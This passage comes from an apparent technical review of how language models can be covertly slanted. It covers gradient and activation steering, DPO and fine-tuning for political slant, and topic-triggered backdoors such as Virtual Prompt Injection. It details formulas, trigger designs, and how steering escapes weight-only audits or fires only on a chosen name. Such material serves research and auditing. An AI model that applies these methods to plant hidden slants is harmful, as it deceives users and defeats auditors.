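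This is still an inference, because no experiment removed only the fourth term while keeping the sentiment goal. The term's weight alone can't explain the drift. In the two translation models the weight was 0.15, which is more than enough for a large drift in the summarisers, yet their trigger-free outputs hardly changed. Translation may leave less room for drift.

The patent summariser probably drifted so far because most of its summaries were already positive, so the fourth term had a lot of positivity to reduce. The automatic choice of α may have made this worse. Because most triggered summaries were positive from the start, the scorer's loss on them would have had a small gradient, and the algorithm gives more weight to the loss with the smaller gradient. That weight, 1 − α, also multiplies the fourth term. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report the values of α that the algorithm chose,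 so this is a guess. The same c = 4 lowered trigger-free positivity by less than a point on BBC news, so a value of c that seems safe on one dataset can fail badly on another.

A KL penalty on trigger-free articles would remove the push towards the opposite label. The scorer's reward $r$ is zero on those articles, so the optimum is exactly the original model. For patents, the target would be the original 83.6% positive instead of 0%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't try this penalty, and the runs without a fourth term suggest that dropping that term might also have worked.

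The penalty might not hold the model at that optimum, though, because a change in sentiment can add very little KL divergence. Moving the share of positive summaries from 83.6% to 44.3% requires a divergence of only about 0.40 nats per summary, if the model changes nothing else. GPT-2's larger drift requires about 0.04. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for 24 tokens. Gao and colleagues note more generally that small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that in training on reasoning problems, when the reward depends only on the final answer, a penalty summed over tokens favours changing the answer and leaving the long reasoning before it alone. Similarly, changing a single adjective can change a summary's sentiment.

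A penalty loose enough to allow a useful slant on articles with the trigger would therefore do little to prevent a smaller slant on articles without it. A developer would need a separate, much stricter penalty for articles without the trigger, and would have to measure the share of positive outputs directly instead of relying on a low KL value. Even a strict penalty directly limits changes only on the inputs for which the developer computes it. If those are all news articles, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in the model's answers to other kinds of questions.

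## Steering during generation without changing the weights

Training's side effects are stored in the weights, so they are present whenever the model is used. Instead of training the model, a developer can steer it as it generates text, either by following a scorer's gradient or by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The weights don't change, so turning the steering off restores the original model exactly.

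### Following the scorer's gradient at every token

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights, without changing those weights. Their method, PPLM, changes the vectors that the model stores about earlier text. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer stores two vectors for every token so far, a key and a value. The next prediction depends on earlier tokens only through these vectors, so changing them alters what the model writes next, much as if the earlier text had been slightly different.

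PPLM produces each token in five steps:

1. The language model runs forward and computes probabilities for the next token.
2. A pseudo-word built from those probabilities goes back into the model as its next input. The scorer rates the resulting activations, which are the model's internal values.
3. A backward pass computes how to change the stored keys and values so that the desired label becomes more likely, and PPLM shifts them slightly in that direction.
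4. A KL penalty, included in the same gradient, keeps the new next-token probabilities close to the original ones.
5. After several such updates, the model runs forward with the changed vectors and draws the next token.

The update in the third step is

$$g = \nabla_{D} \log p(\text{label} \mid H + D), \qquad D \leftarrow D + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\|g\|^{\gamma}}$$

Here $H$ is the stored keys and values, $D$ is the change to them (initially zero), $g$ is the gradient of the desired label's log-probability, and α is the step size. With γ = 1, the setting for sentiment, dividing by the gradient's length makes every step equally long. Dathathri and colleagues used ten updates per token.

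Dathathri and colleagues used pseudo-words despite their bias because they expected Gumbel-softmax and REINFORCE to converge more slowly. Their scorer was a single layer that took the language model's activations as input, so it had no separate tokenizer to match to the language model's.

As a further safeguard, they drew each token from a mixture of the changed probabilities $\tilde p$ and the original ones $p$, proportional to $\tilde p^{\,0.95}\, p^{\,0.05}$. This limits steering only weakly, because if steering raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the mixture still gives it a probability of about 6%.

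They trained the scorer on sentences from film reviews, then tested it on 15 unrelated openings, such as "The potato" and "The lake". Human annotators judged the sentiment and rated fluency from 1 to 5:

| Method | Desired sentiment | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Best of ten unmodified texts, as rated by the scorer | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradient steering | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
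| Gradient steering, best of ten | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

Gradient steering alone moved sentiment no further than generating ten unsteered texts and keeping the best. Combining the two methods worked much better than using either alone. Annotators found the text from gradient steering alone noticeably less fluent, but its perplexity hardly changed, so a developer who relied on perplexity would have missed the problem.

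Stronger steering eventually degrades the text. In another test, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the sentiment scorer with a list of science words and raised α from 0.0001 to 0.1. At 0.05 and above, the model's remarks about the potato ended with the word "experiment" repeated over and over.

PPLM is also slow, because every token needs repeated forward and backward passes. *GeDi* (2020) reports that a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights took 0.060 seconds per token without steering and 3.116 with PPLM. At that rate, a 256-token text takes about 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. GeDi uses a smaller language model to estimate how each candidate token would affect the label. It needs no gradient during generation and took 0.095 seconds per token. Human raters gave its positive texts 3.65 or 3.85 on a five-point positivity scale, depending on how the smaller model was trained, compared with 3.53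 for PPLM and 3.18 for the unsteered model.

### Using gradients to choose words

More recent methods apply the gradient to actual words. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, let the language model write a complete draft and then compute the scorer's gradient on it. For every position $i$ and every token $j$ in the vocabulary, the gradient $g_{ij}$ estimates how much the score would change if token $j$ stood there. Their method, DAB, draws one "bias token" for each position:

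$$b_i \sim \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{g_{ij}\,(1 - \hat y_{ij})}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\hat y_{ij}$ is 1 for the token already in the draft and 0 for all others, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the draw favours the largest gradients. These bias tokens needn't form a sentence. They only guide a second draft, which the language model writes from left to right:

$$y_i = \arg\max_j \big(z_{ij} - w_i\, r_i\, \|e_{b_i} - e_j\|^2\big)$$

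Here $z_{ij}$ is the ordinary logit, $e_j$ the embedding of token $j$, $w_i$ the strength of the steering, and $r_i$ a factor that scales the penalty to the size of the logits. If the bias token is "brilliant", words with similar embeddings, perhaps "excellent", get a smaller penalty than others. The ordinary logits still affect the choice, so the model can pick a word that fits the sentence. DAB repeats the two steps several times and returns the draft that the scorer rates highest. The weights of both models stay fixed, and the scorer rates only real text, not blends of tokens.

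Pynadath and Zhang tested steering toward positive sentiment on the PPLM openings, with continuations of 12, 20 and 50 tokens. The guiding scorer gave DAB's texts an average probability of 0.992 of being positive, while two classifiers not used for steering gave 0.975 and 0.894. The gap was wider for BOLT, an older method that adjusts continuous vectors instead of choosing tokens. Its texts averaged 0.903 with the guiding scorer, but 0.878 and 0.747 with the other two classifiers. A guiding scorer therefore overstates the effect, by an amount that varies with the method.

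DAB was nearly as fluent as BOLT, with a perplexity of 11.8 against 9.9 and a grammar score of 0.860 against 0.874. It also ran more than twice as fast, at 23.2 tokens per second against 9.5, because BOLT has to send gradients back through the whole generation. LM-Steer, which trains a small transformation in advance, scored 0.900 on one of the three classifiers against DAB's 0.894, although Pynadath and Zhang describe DAB as the best on all three. Those two scores are effectively tied, and LM-Steer's text was far less fluent, with a perplexity of 72. The comparison uses only automatic measures and leaves out the unsteered model, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how far any of them moved the sentiment.

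*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that intervenes only where the language model is uncertain. When the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold, the method inserts the token that a reward model's gradient ranks highest. The language model then continues until the next uncertain point. The method tries several such continuations and keeps the one with the highest reward. In one safety test, inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text.

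Lin and Zhang's reward model rated general answer quality, so their results are only indirect evidence about steering opinions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, from 44.1% to 54.0%. Keeping the best of several continuations without using the gradient gave 52.9%, so the gradient added only about one of the ten points. It mattered more on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, which succeeded 54% of the time originally, 38% with selection alone, and 26% with the gradient added. As in the PPLM experiment, much of the benefit came from selecting among several texts, which doesn't require a differentiable scorer.

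### Finding a direction once

Activation steering needs no scorer gradient during generation. The developer runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and records the activations at some layer. In the simplest version, the steering vector is the difference between the two averages, and the software adds a multiple of it whenever the model writes:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

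The later layers then process $h'$ as usual. A larger α steers harder, and a negative one steers the opposite way.

A difference of averages can mix the intended property with anything else that distinguishes the two sets. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Each entry, called a feature, may correspond to something fairly specific. They counted how often each feature was active in texts with the desired property and in texts with the opposite one. They kept the features with the largest differences, took their average values, converted them back into an activation vector, and added that vector, scaled by α, to the model's activations.

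To test whether this could reverse a stance, they gave GPT-2-small the opening of a statement that took one side and had a Qwen model judge whether the continuation took the opposite side. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed, and the intervention always acted on the sixth layer.

| Method | Disagrees after an agreeing opening | Agrees after a disagreeing opening | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23% | 39% | not given |
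| LoRA fine-tuning | 26% | 53% | 5.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44% | 76% | 3.8 |
| Steering, α = 0.1 | 36% | 66% | 10.3 |
| Steering, α = 0.3 | 66% | 69% | 13.0 |

Steering did better than full fine-tuning in one direction and worse in the other. Chen and colleagues checked for damage to the text using perplexity and a count of distinct words and phrases. The steered text remained varied, but its perplexity was much higher than that of text from the fine-tuned models. The researchers acknowledge that neither measure shows that a continuation is coherent or true.

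The stance result has a larger weakness. Chen and colleagues chose and tested the features on the same 972 sentences, so the effect may be smaller on new ones. In one of their examples, they steered the opening "The passage of the AI Act will" towards opposition, but the model wrote that the act would make it easier for companies to develop and sell AI products, which reads as support. When they used negative-sentiment features from film reviews, the model continued the same opening by writing about turning the act into a movie. The features apparently captured some of the reviews' subject matter as well as their tone.

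The sentiment experiments, which used separate data for testing, show that excessive steering strength (α) raises perplexity sharply for little gain in positive continuations. At α = 0.6, 98.4% of continuations of negative openings were positive, with a perplexity of 33.8 against 29.3 for the original model. Raising α to 2.1 added less than one percentage point but increased perplexity to 125.8.

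### A random neuron as a control

Any large enough disturbance may change a model's tone, so comparing the steered model with the unsteered one can't show that a particular direction caused the change. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, controlled for this by steering randomly chosen neurons with equal strength. "Social stance" in their title means how warm or distant a chatbot character is towards the user, not whether it is for or against something, but the same control would work equally well for political opinion.

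They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, ran all 16 through Qwen3.5-4B, and looked for neurons whose activation differed most between the two kinds. The model has 32 layers with 9,216 such neurons each. Each neuron contributes its own fixed vector $w_n$, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer. To steer neuron $n$, they raised its activation by

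$$\Delta a_n = d\, \frac{m}{\|w_n\|}$$

where $m$ is the typical length of the running total at that layer and $d$ is the dose. The added vector always has length $|d|\,m$, so a dose of 0.3 amounts to 30% of the typical length, whichever neuron receives it. That makes the comparison with random neurons fair.

All conditions used the same weights, character prompt, incoming messages and random seeds. Three language models rated the unlabeled replies for distance on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 1.08 to 1.17 without steering and 2.58 to 2.96 with the selected neuron, number 7515 in layer 9, at a dose of 0.3. Three random neurons from the same layer, tested as a control, gave averages between 1.17 and 2.00. The random neuron with the largest effect produced 38% to 48% of the selected neuron's increase, depending on the rater.

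A blind human comparison gave limited support. Only one reviewer's answers survive. That reviewer found many pairs about the same, but when they noticed a difference, the selected neuron's reply was the more distant one.

Steering did more damage when the model had the character prompt. Without it, on six ordinary assistant tasks, ratings for completing the task only fell from 4.06 to 3.97 at a dose of 0.3. With it, ratings for coherence fell from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6, and the model sometimes avoided the question. When asked for 9 times 6, the model answered correctly in all three unsteered trials and in eight of nine trials with random neurons. With the selected neuron at a dose of 0.3, it answered correctly only one time in three, and some of the other replies were "Who cares about math". That reply sounds distant, so it would score well if replies were rated only on distance,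 even though it doesn't answer the question.

Chawla and Dhiman also tried four neurons that others had published as controls for a personality or habit. None produced the guarded character they wanted. One, called "Partner", mostly made the model insert words such as "partner", which a keyword count would score as strong steering.

### Steering political answers

The closest test for political opinion comes from Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements to agree or disagree with, in 14 languages. Within each model family, larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, though the validity of such questionnaires is a separate matter. They tested steering on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in five languages.

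It acted on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Gurgurov and colleagues trained a small classifier on each head's output to separate 1,280 liberal texts from 1,280 conservative ones. The best head allowed 90% accuracy. They selected the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total, and added to each head's output

$$\alpha\, \sigma\, v, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|}$$

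where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the head's average outputs for the two kinds of text, and σ is the normal spread of its output along $v$. Their main setting, α = 25, therefore moves each of the 256 heads by 25 standard deviations, which is a very large push.

The weights, the statements and the word-by-word decoding procedure stayed fixed. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the prompt. Vectors that Gurgurov and colleagues had computed from English texts also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. They checked for damage by counting refusals and irrelevant replies, averaged over the wordings:

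| Language | Unusable answers out of 62, unsteered | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

In Turkish, liberal steering made more than half of the answers unusable, so the model's new position is calculated from the remaining 29 statements. In Romanian, raising α to 30 made more than half of the answers unusable in both steering directions. English had far fewer unusable answers, but this count doesn't measure whether steering made the model worse at other tasks.

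### How the test changes the measured effect

The format of a test can determine how large a steering effect appears, even when the model and the steering are fixed. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Noise Out, Bias In* with diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over many steps. They steered LLaDA-8B-Instruct towards prejudiced answers on 400 questions with three options: a member of a target group, a member of another group, and a statement that the question doesn't give enough information. The last option was always correct. During generation, their software measured the probability of the target answer and adjusted the steering strength accordingly, while the weights, prompts and steering direction stayed fixed.

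They measured the effect as the share of answers naming the target group minus the share naming the other group. For questions with Black people as the target, steering raised this gap from 1.8 to 16.7 percentage points. They asked each question three times, with the target as option A, B or C, to balance the order of the options. In the steered model, the gap was 39.5 points when the target was option A and averaged 5.3 when it was B or C. Testing only one order could therefore have made the effect look much larger or smaller.

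The results also depended on the rule for reading answers. With older people as the target and a constant steering strength, a strict rule that required the answer to begin with a letter classed 19.0% of outputs as invalid. A looser rule that also accepted answers in prose reduced this to 7.5% and raised the measured gap from 25.8 to 30.8 points.

Invalid answers can look like successful steering. On a second benchmark, the unsteered model chose the unprejudiced answer much more often than the prejudiced one, giving a gap of −44.3. A method that turned every output into nonsense would have a gap of zero, which looks like a shift of 44.3 points towards prejudice. One comparison method did this, and Hashmi and colleagues classed it as a failure. They list the share of invalid outputs beside every gap. On the Black-target questions, 7.8% of outputs were invalid with their own method, compared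 with none without steering.

Steering with a constant strength can do needless damage. When Hashmi and colleagues applied their method's average strength as a constant in the same study, the gap was only 3.5 points and 20.8% of outputs were invalid, because some questions needed stronger steering than others. Timing also matters. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found that one small diffusion model had formed half of its internal signal for a text's topic after 2% of the steps, but needed 23% for sentiment. Steering equally hard at every step reduced text quality and shifted properties they hadn't meant to change. Concentrating the steering on the steps when the property was forming gave a better balance between control and quality.

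### Steering compared with training

Activation steering requires access to a model's internal values while it runs. The developer, an operator who has downloaded the weights, and an intruder who controls the serving software (the case Hashmi and colleagues studied) all have this access, but a customer who receives only finished text from someone else's server does not. GeDi needs less access because it uses only the next-token probabilities. Hashmi and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one graphics card to prepare for each target. Chen and colleagues spent about 30 hours training their sparse autoencoder, but could then reuse it for several properties.

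Training takes more time at the start but adds none per token afterwards. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took 22 hours to spin a summariser, and PPLM would add that much running time over only about 26,000 tokens, or a hundred texts of 256 tokens. The comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ, but it suggests that steering through a gradient at every token makes sense mainly for small experiments. Adding a fixed vector, by contrast, takes very little computation.

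Steering is also easier to undo than training. Removing the added vector restores the original model, whereas a spun summariser kept about a seventh of its slant after further training on clean data. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, sharing them doesn't pass on the slant. A supplier who wants to slant other people's models has to train the slant in or persuade them to run altered software. An auditor who examines only the weights won't find steering either, so Hashmi and colleagues recommend testing the running service.

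Software can change the steering between messages. In short dialogues where Chawla and Dhiman reversed the dose on a schedule, three raters judged that the replies moved in the planned direction on 18 to 21 of 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. An operator could also turn steering on only for requests that contain a chosen name. The unmodified model would then handle all other requests, avoiding the drift that spinning caused in summaries without the trigger. None of these studies tested such a rule, and a simple one would miss references that don't use the name.

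Steering is much less precise once it is on. The evasive answers to arithmetic, the act that became a movie and the unusable Turkish answers were all side effects of steering meant to change something else. Training can include a loss for each behaviour the developer wants to keep, such as summarising accurately, but with a fixed vector the developer can only adjust how strongly, where and when it is applied, and then check the results.

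Few experiments directly compare steering with fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' stance test, steering worked better in one direction and fine-tuning in the other. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a model that Ziegler and colleagues had trained on human ratings of positivity. Annotators found the desired sentiment in 84.4% of PPLM's texts and 13.3% of the trained model's. But each PPLM text was the best of ten samples, while the trained model produced only one and had been trained to continue passages from novels, not openings like "The potato". Chawla and Dhiman left for later work a simpler comparison between steering and a prompt that describes the desired personality.

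## Slant taught through examples, and its spread to other subjects

The main alternative to using a scorer's gradient is to train the model on requests paired with slanted responses. Because these examples are readable, imitating them doesn't push the model towards the strings of positive words that satisfied the sentiment scorers. The drawback is that a response expressing an opinion about taxes also has a tone, a vocabulary and often a recognisable political outlook, and the model may learn those too.

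### Imitating slanted responses

Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary cross-entropy training on pairs of requests and responses. To slant a model on one subject, a developer can combine slanted responses on that subject, $D_t$, with ordinary responses to other requests, $D_b$. Das and colleagues minimise

$$L = L_{SFT}(D_t) + \lambda\, L_{SFT}(D_b)$$

where $L_{SFT}$ is the average cross-entropy and λ, which they set to 1, is the weight of the ordinary responses. A well-written slanted response is both slanted and relevant, so a single term can teach both properties. Unlike the spinning loss, this one has no term that pushes ordinary outputs towards the opposite sentiment.

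### Preferring one response to another

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, trains on two responses to the same request $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. To teach a slant, the developer marks the slanted response as preferred. The loss for each pair is

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

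where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, π is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the original.

The loss follows from the optimum under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The term $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses. The remaining expression contains only the two language models, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss.

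In the earlier example, where a model completes "The council ... the plan", the rewards were +1 for "hailed" and −1 for "attacked". At the optimum for β = 1, the probability of "hailed" rose from 0.10 to 0.277 and that of "attacked" fell from 0.30 to 0.112. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.02 and −0.98, which differ by 2, as the rewards do. A rater with these rewards would prefer "hailed" to "attacked" 88% of the time. Training on enough of that rater's choices among the three words would produce the same model, without anyone computing a reward.

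*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL limit as implicit in the use of the reference model. This limit is weaker than it sounds when the slanted response wins every comparison. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so there is no finite optimum, and in practice the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the model moves. A small β weakens the limit further. Das and colleagues used 0.01, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had tried values from 0.05 to 5 in their sentiment experiment. At 0.01, lowering the loss from 0.69 to 0.31 requires the gap in log-probability between the two responses to change by 100 nats relative to the reference model, or half a nat per token if each response has 200 tokens. Like any KL penalty, the limit also applies directly only to the requests used in training.

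DPO can use a scorer without its gradient. Rafailov and colleagues gave a version of GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive of two continuations. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It even beat PPO runs that received the classifier's scores directly. As in GRADE, though, the same classifier was used to train the model and to measure the result.

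### Answering as if given a hidden instruction

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to behave as though every request on a chosen subject ended with an instruction that the user never wrote. The subject of the request triggers this behaviour, rather than a particular word. If the instruction is to describe Joe Biden negatively, a request to analyse his health care plan gets a negative analysis. They used supervised fine-tuning on responses that another model wrote while following the instruction, but left the instruction itself out of the training data, so the model had to learn its effect from the responses.

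They used Alpaca, a seven-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions, and replaced 520 of its 52,000 training examples. ChatGPT then labelled the responses to 200 new requests on each subject as positive, neutral or negative, and GPT-4 rated their quality from 1 to 10:

| Intended slant | Original model | Original model, openly instructed | After training | Quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
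| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 7.3, 5.3 |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 7.0, 4.4 |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 7.4, 6.4 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 7.3, 6.6 |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 7.0, 6.0 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 7.4, 6.7 |

Training worked better than giving the original model the instruction openly, because Alpaca was not very good at following it. The model that wrote the examples followed the instruction well, and for negative slant the trained model came close to matching its results. Quality on the chosen subject fell by up to 2.6 points, but on general requests it stayed within 0.1 of the original 5.1.

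The slant was hard to produce for some requests, as it was for the grimmest news articles in the spinning experiments. A question about which president Biden served under has a factual answer, and a request to list his achievements calls for praise. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is why doubling the number of slanted examples brought no further gain.

They also tested hand-picked contrast subjects and report little effect on them. In a parallel experiment, they trained the model to insert a harmless line of code into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python questions and 3.0% of answers to Java questions, so the behaviour was mostly confined to Python.

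### Heavier training on Llama 2

Yan and colleagues assumed that an outsider could alter only a small part of the data. Das and colleagues asked what the company building the model could do, since it can slant every training example. In over 1,000 evaluations, they compared Virtual Prompt Injection, plain supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the same three subjects. They also tested two methods triggered by arbitrary words such as "lorry".

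Most of the experiments used the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, and slanted examples made up between 5% and 100% of the data. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the responses from 0 to 10, which the researchers divided by ten. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU. This table gives the highest negativity that each method reached, with the same model's MMLU score in brackets:

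| Method | Abortion | Joe Biden | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.52 (0.46) | 0.53 (0.46) | 0.53 (0.46) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.25 (0.43) | 0.46 (0.43) | 0.58 (0.42) |
| DPO | 0.22 (0.39) | 0.61 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.35 to 0.43) |
| Better of the two word-trigger methods | 0.28 (0.44) | 0.33 (0.44) | 0.37 (0.44) |

The highest score, 0.61, came from a damaged model, whose MMLU score of 0.21 is below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The weak tie to the reference model may have contributed, though Das and colleagues say their settings gave the best balance they found. DPO's results were also erratic. As the share of slanted examples rose from 5% to 100%, its scores for Biden were 0.61, 0.35, 0.32 and 0.43. Apart from some of the DPO runs, MMLU stayed within about 0.05 of the original score.

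Virtual Prompt Injection is also a form of supervised fine-tuning, but it worked better than the plain version. With 5% slanted examples, it reached 0.45 for Biden and 0.51 for OpenAI, while plain fine-tuning stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 on every subject until all the examples were slanted. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to which model wrote the examples, GPT-4 for Virtual Prompt Injection and Llama 2 for the plain version. That seems plausible, but the two methods also used different training settings, which may also have contributed.

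Llama 2 dates from 2023, and it is much smaller and scores far lower on MMLU than current chat models. The 13-billion-weight version gave similar results where the researchers tested it. Plain fine-tuning on only slanted examples raised its negativity to 0.44 for Biden and 0.57 for OpenAI. Yan and colleagues also found little change in negative slant between the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Alpaca. These comparisons cover too narrow a range to show how a current model would respond.

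### Whether positive slant is harder to teach

Training for positive slant barely lowered the negativity scores. The best result was 0.10, only 0.03 below the original model's score. Some DPO models became more negative, and one reached 0.22 for Biden. Das and colleagues agree with Yan and colleagues that the original model was already positive, which left little room for improvement.

The rating scale may be a simpler explanation. GPT-5-nano's instructions defined 0 as "no negativity (positive, or supportive)", so a neutral answer and an enthusiastic one would both score 0, and a model that moved from one to the other would show no change. The results therefore don't show whether the model failed to learn positive slant or the scale failed to measure it.

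Yan and colleagues' labels do separate positive from neutral, and by that measure positive training worked well. On abortion, it raised the share of positive answers from 35.5% to 73.0%. It closed 60% of the remaining distance to 100% for Biden, 83% for OpenAI and 58% for abortion, while negative training closed 45%, 70% and 24%. The positive gains for Biden and OpenAI were small because there was little room to rise, but these results give no sign that positive slant is harder to teach.

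Das and colleagues also suggest that positive slant is harder to optimise. They found that Llama 2 gave the positive training responses a lower probability than the negative ones. For Biden, for example, perplexity was 7.24 on the positive responses and 5.39 on the negative ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was already positive, unless the positive examples were much more effusive than its usual answers. Unlikely text also produces a larger loss and usually a larger gradient, so high initial perplexity doesn't show that training will fail.

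### Economics lessons that changed views on crime

MMLU doesn't measure whether a model slanted on one subject has also changed its opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions and had each answered from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. The answers used dry academic prose and were factually defensible and mild enough to pass a moderation filter. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses the costs of taxing capital, and the left-leaning one stresses how concentrated capital income is. The researchers checked that the answers stayed on economics, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 on each set.

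They call the spread of a slant to subjects absent from the training data ideological generalisation. To measure it, a judge model scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt $p$ and a dimension $k$, such as social values, the shift is

$$\Delta_k(p) = \bar{s}_k(p, m_{ft}) - \bar{s}_k(p, m_{base})$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score over repeated answers, $m_{ft}$ the fine-tuned model and $m_{base}$ the original. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

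Amplification compares training with prompting. Graham and colleagues gave the original model five of the training examples in its system prompt and told it to answer in the same style and with the same values on all topics. They then subtracted the shift this caused from the shift caused by fine-tuning. Negative numbers mean a move to the right:

| Subject of the questions | Right: trained | Right: prompted | Left: trained | Left: prompted |
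|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.23 | −0.22 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment and nature | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Health and medicine | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Average of ten subjects other than economics | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Both trained models shifted significantly on all ten other subjects. The right-leaning model shifted further on criminal justice than on economics, the only subject it was trained on. Answers to control questions about hobbies and practical skills hardly changed.

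Amplification was large for the right-leaning model, averaging 0.19 across the ten subjects, and small for the left-leaning one, at 0.04. Five left-leaning examples in a prompt produced most of the effect of training on 200. Graham and colleagues recommend such prompts as an easy way to preview what fine-tuning will do, but warn that fine-tuning can cause large shifts where prompting causes none. For the right-leaning model, prompting was a poor predictor of the effects of fine-tuning, and on criminal justice it predicted a shift in the wrong direction.

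General ability stayed almost unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 94.6%, the right-leaning one 94.1% and the left-leaning one 94.5%. But when the researchers asked the models what they thought about eight groups or topics, such as immigrants or gay marriage, a judge classed 28% of the right-leaning model's answers as extreme, compared with 1% of the left-leaning model's and none of the original's.

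GPT-4.1 judged its own fine-tuned versions, so the checks without a judge are important. When each question offered a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the model trained on left-leaning economics chose the left-leaning option 84% of the time, while the right-leaning model chose it 23% of the time. Graham and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 1,506 opinion-poll questions with those of American voters. The original model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047 on a similarity scale. Right-leaning training reduced this gap to 0.008, and left-leaning training raised it to 0.072. These shifts are in the same direction as the judge's scores but look much smaller, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

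Training data with a less obvious slant had similar effects. Applied business and finance answers produced about three quarters of the shift on other subjects. Fifty answers about workplace policy, which explained individual complaints as systemic problems, produced about 90% of the left-leaning economics effect. Even the balanced economics answers moved the model slightly to the right on all ten subjects. A developer who trains a model to be neutral on one subject may therefore move it on others.

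Graham and colleagues think the model partly infers what kind of person wrote the examples and then answers as that person would. For instance, training on answers that preferred country music to hip-hop moved the model to the right on criminal justice by 0.30. Some of the spread may be shallower, since models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to turn right at an imaginary fork in the road.

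The effect was weaker in Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion weights, at −0.04 and +0.09. It also weakened in GPT-4.1 when the economics examples were mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples about programming and practical tasks. The right-leaning model then shifted significantly on only two of the ten subjects, but the left-leaning one still shifted on all ten, by about half as much as before. This may help explain why Yan and colleagues saw little effect on their contrast subjects, since 99% of their training data was ordinary. They also measured sentiment towards each subject, which could miss a change in political outlook.

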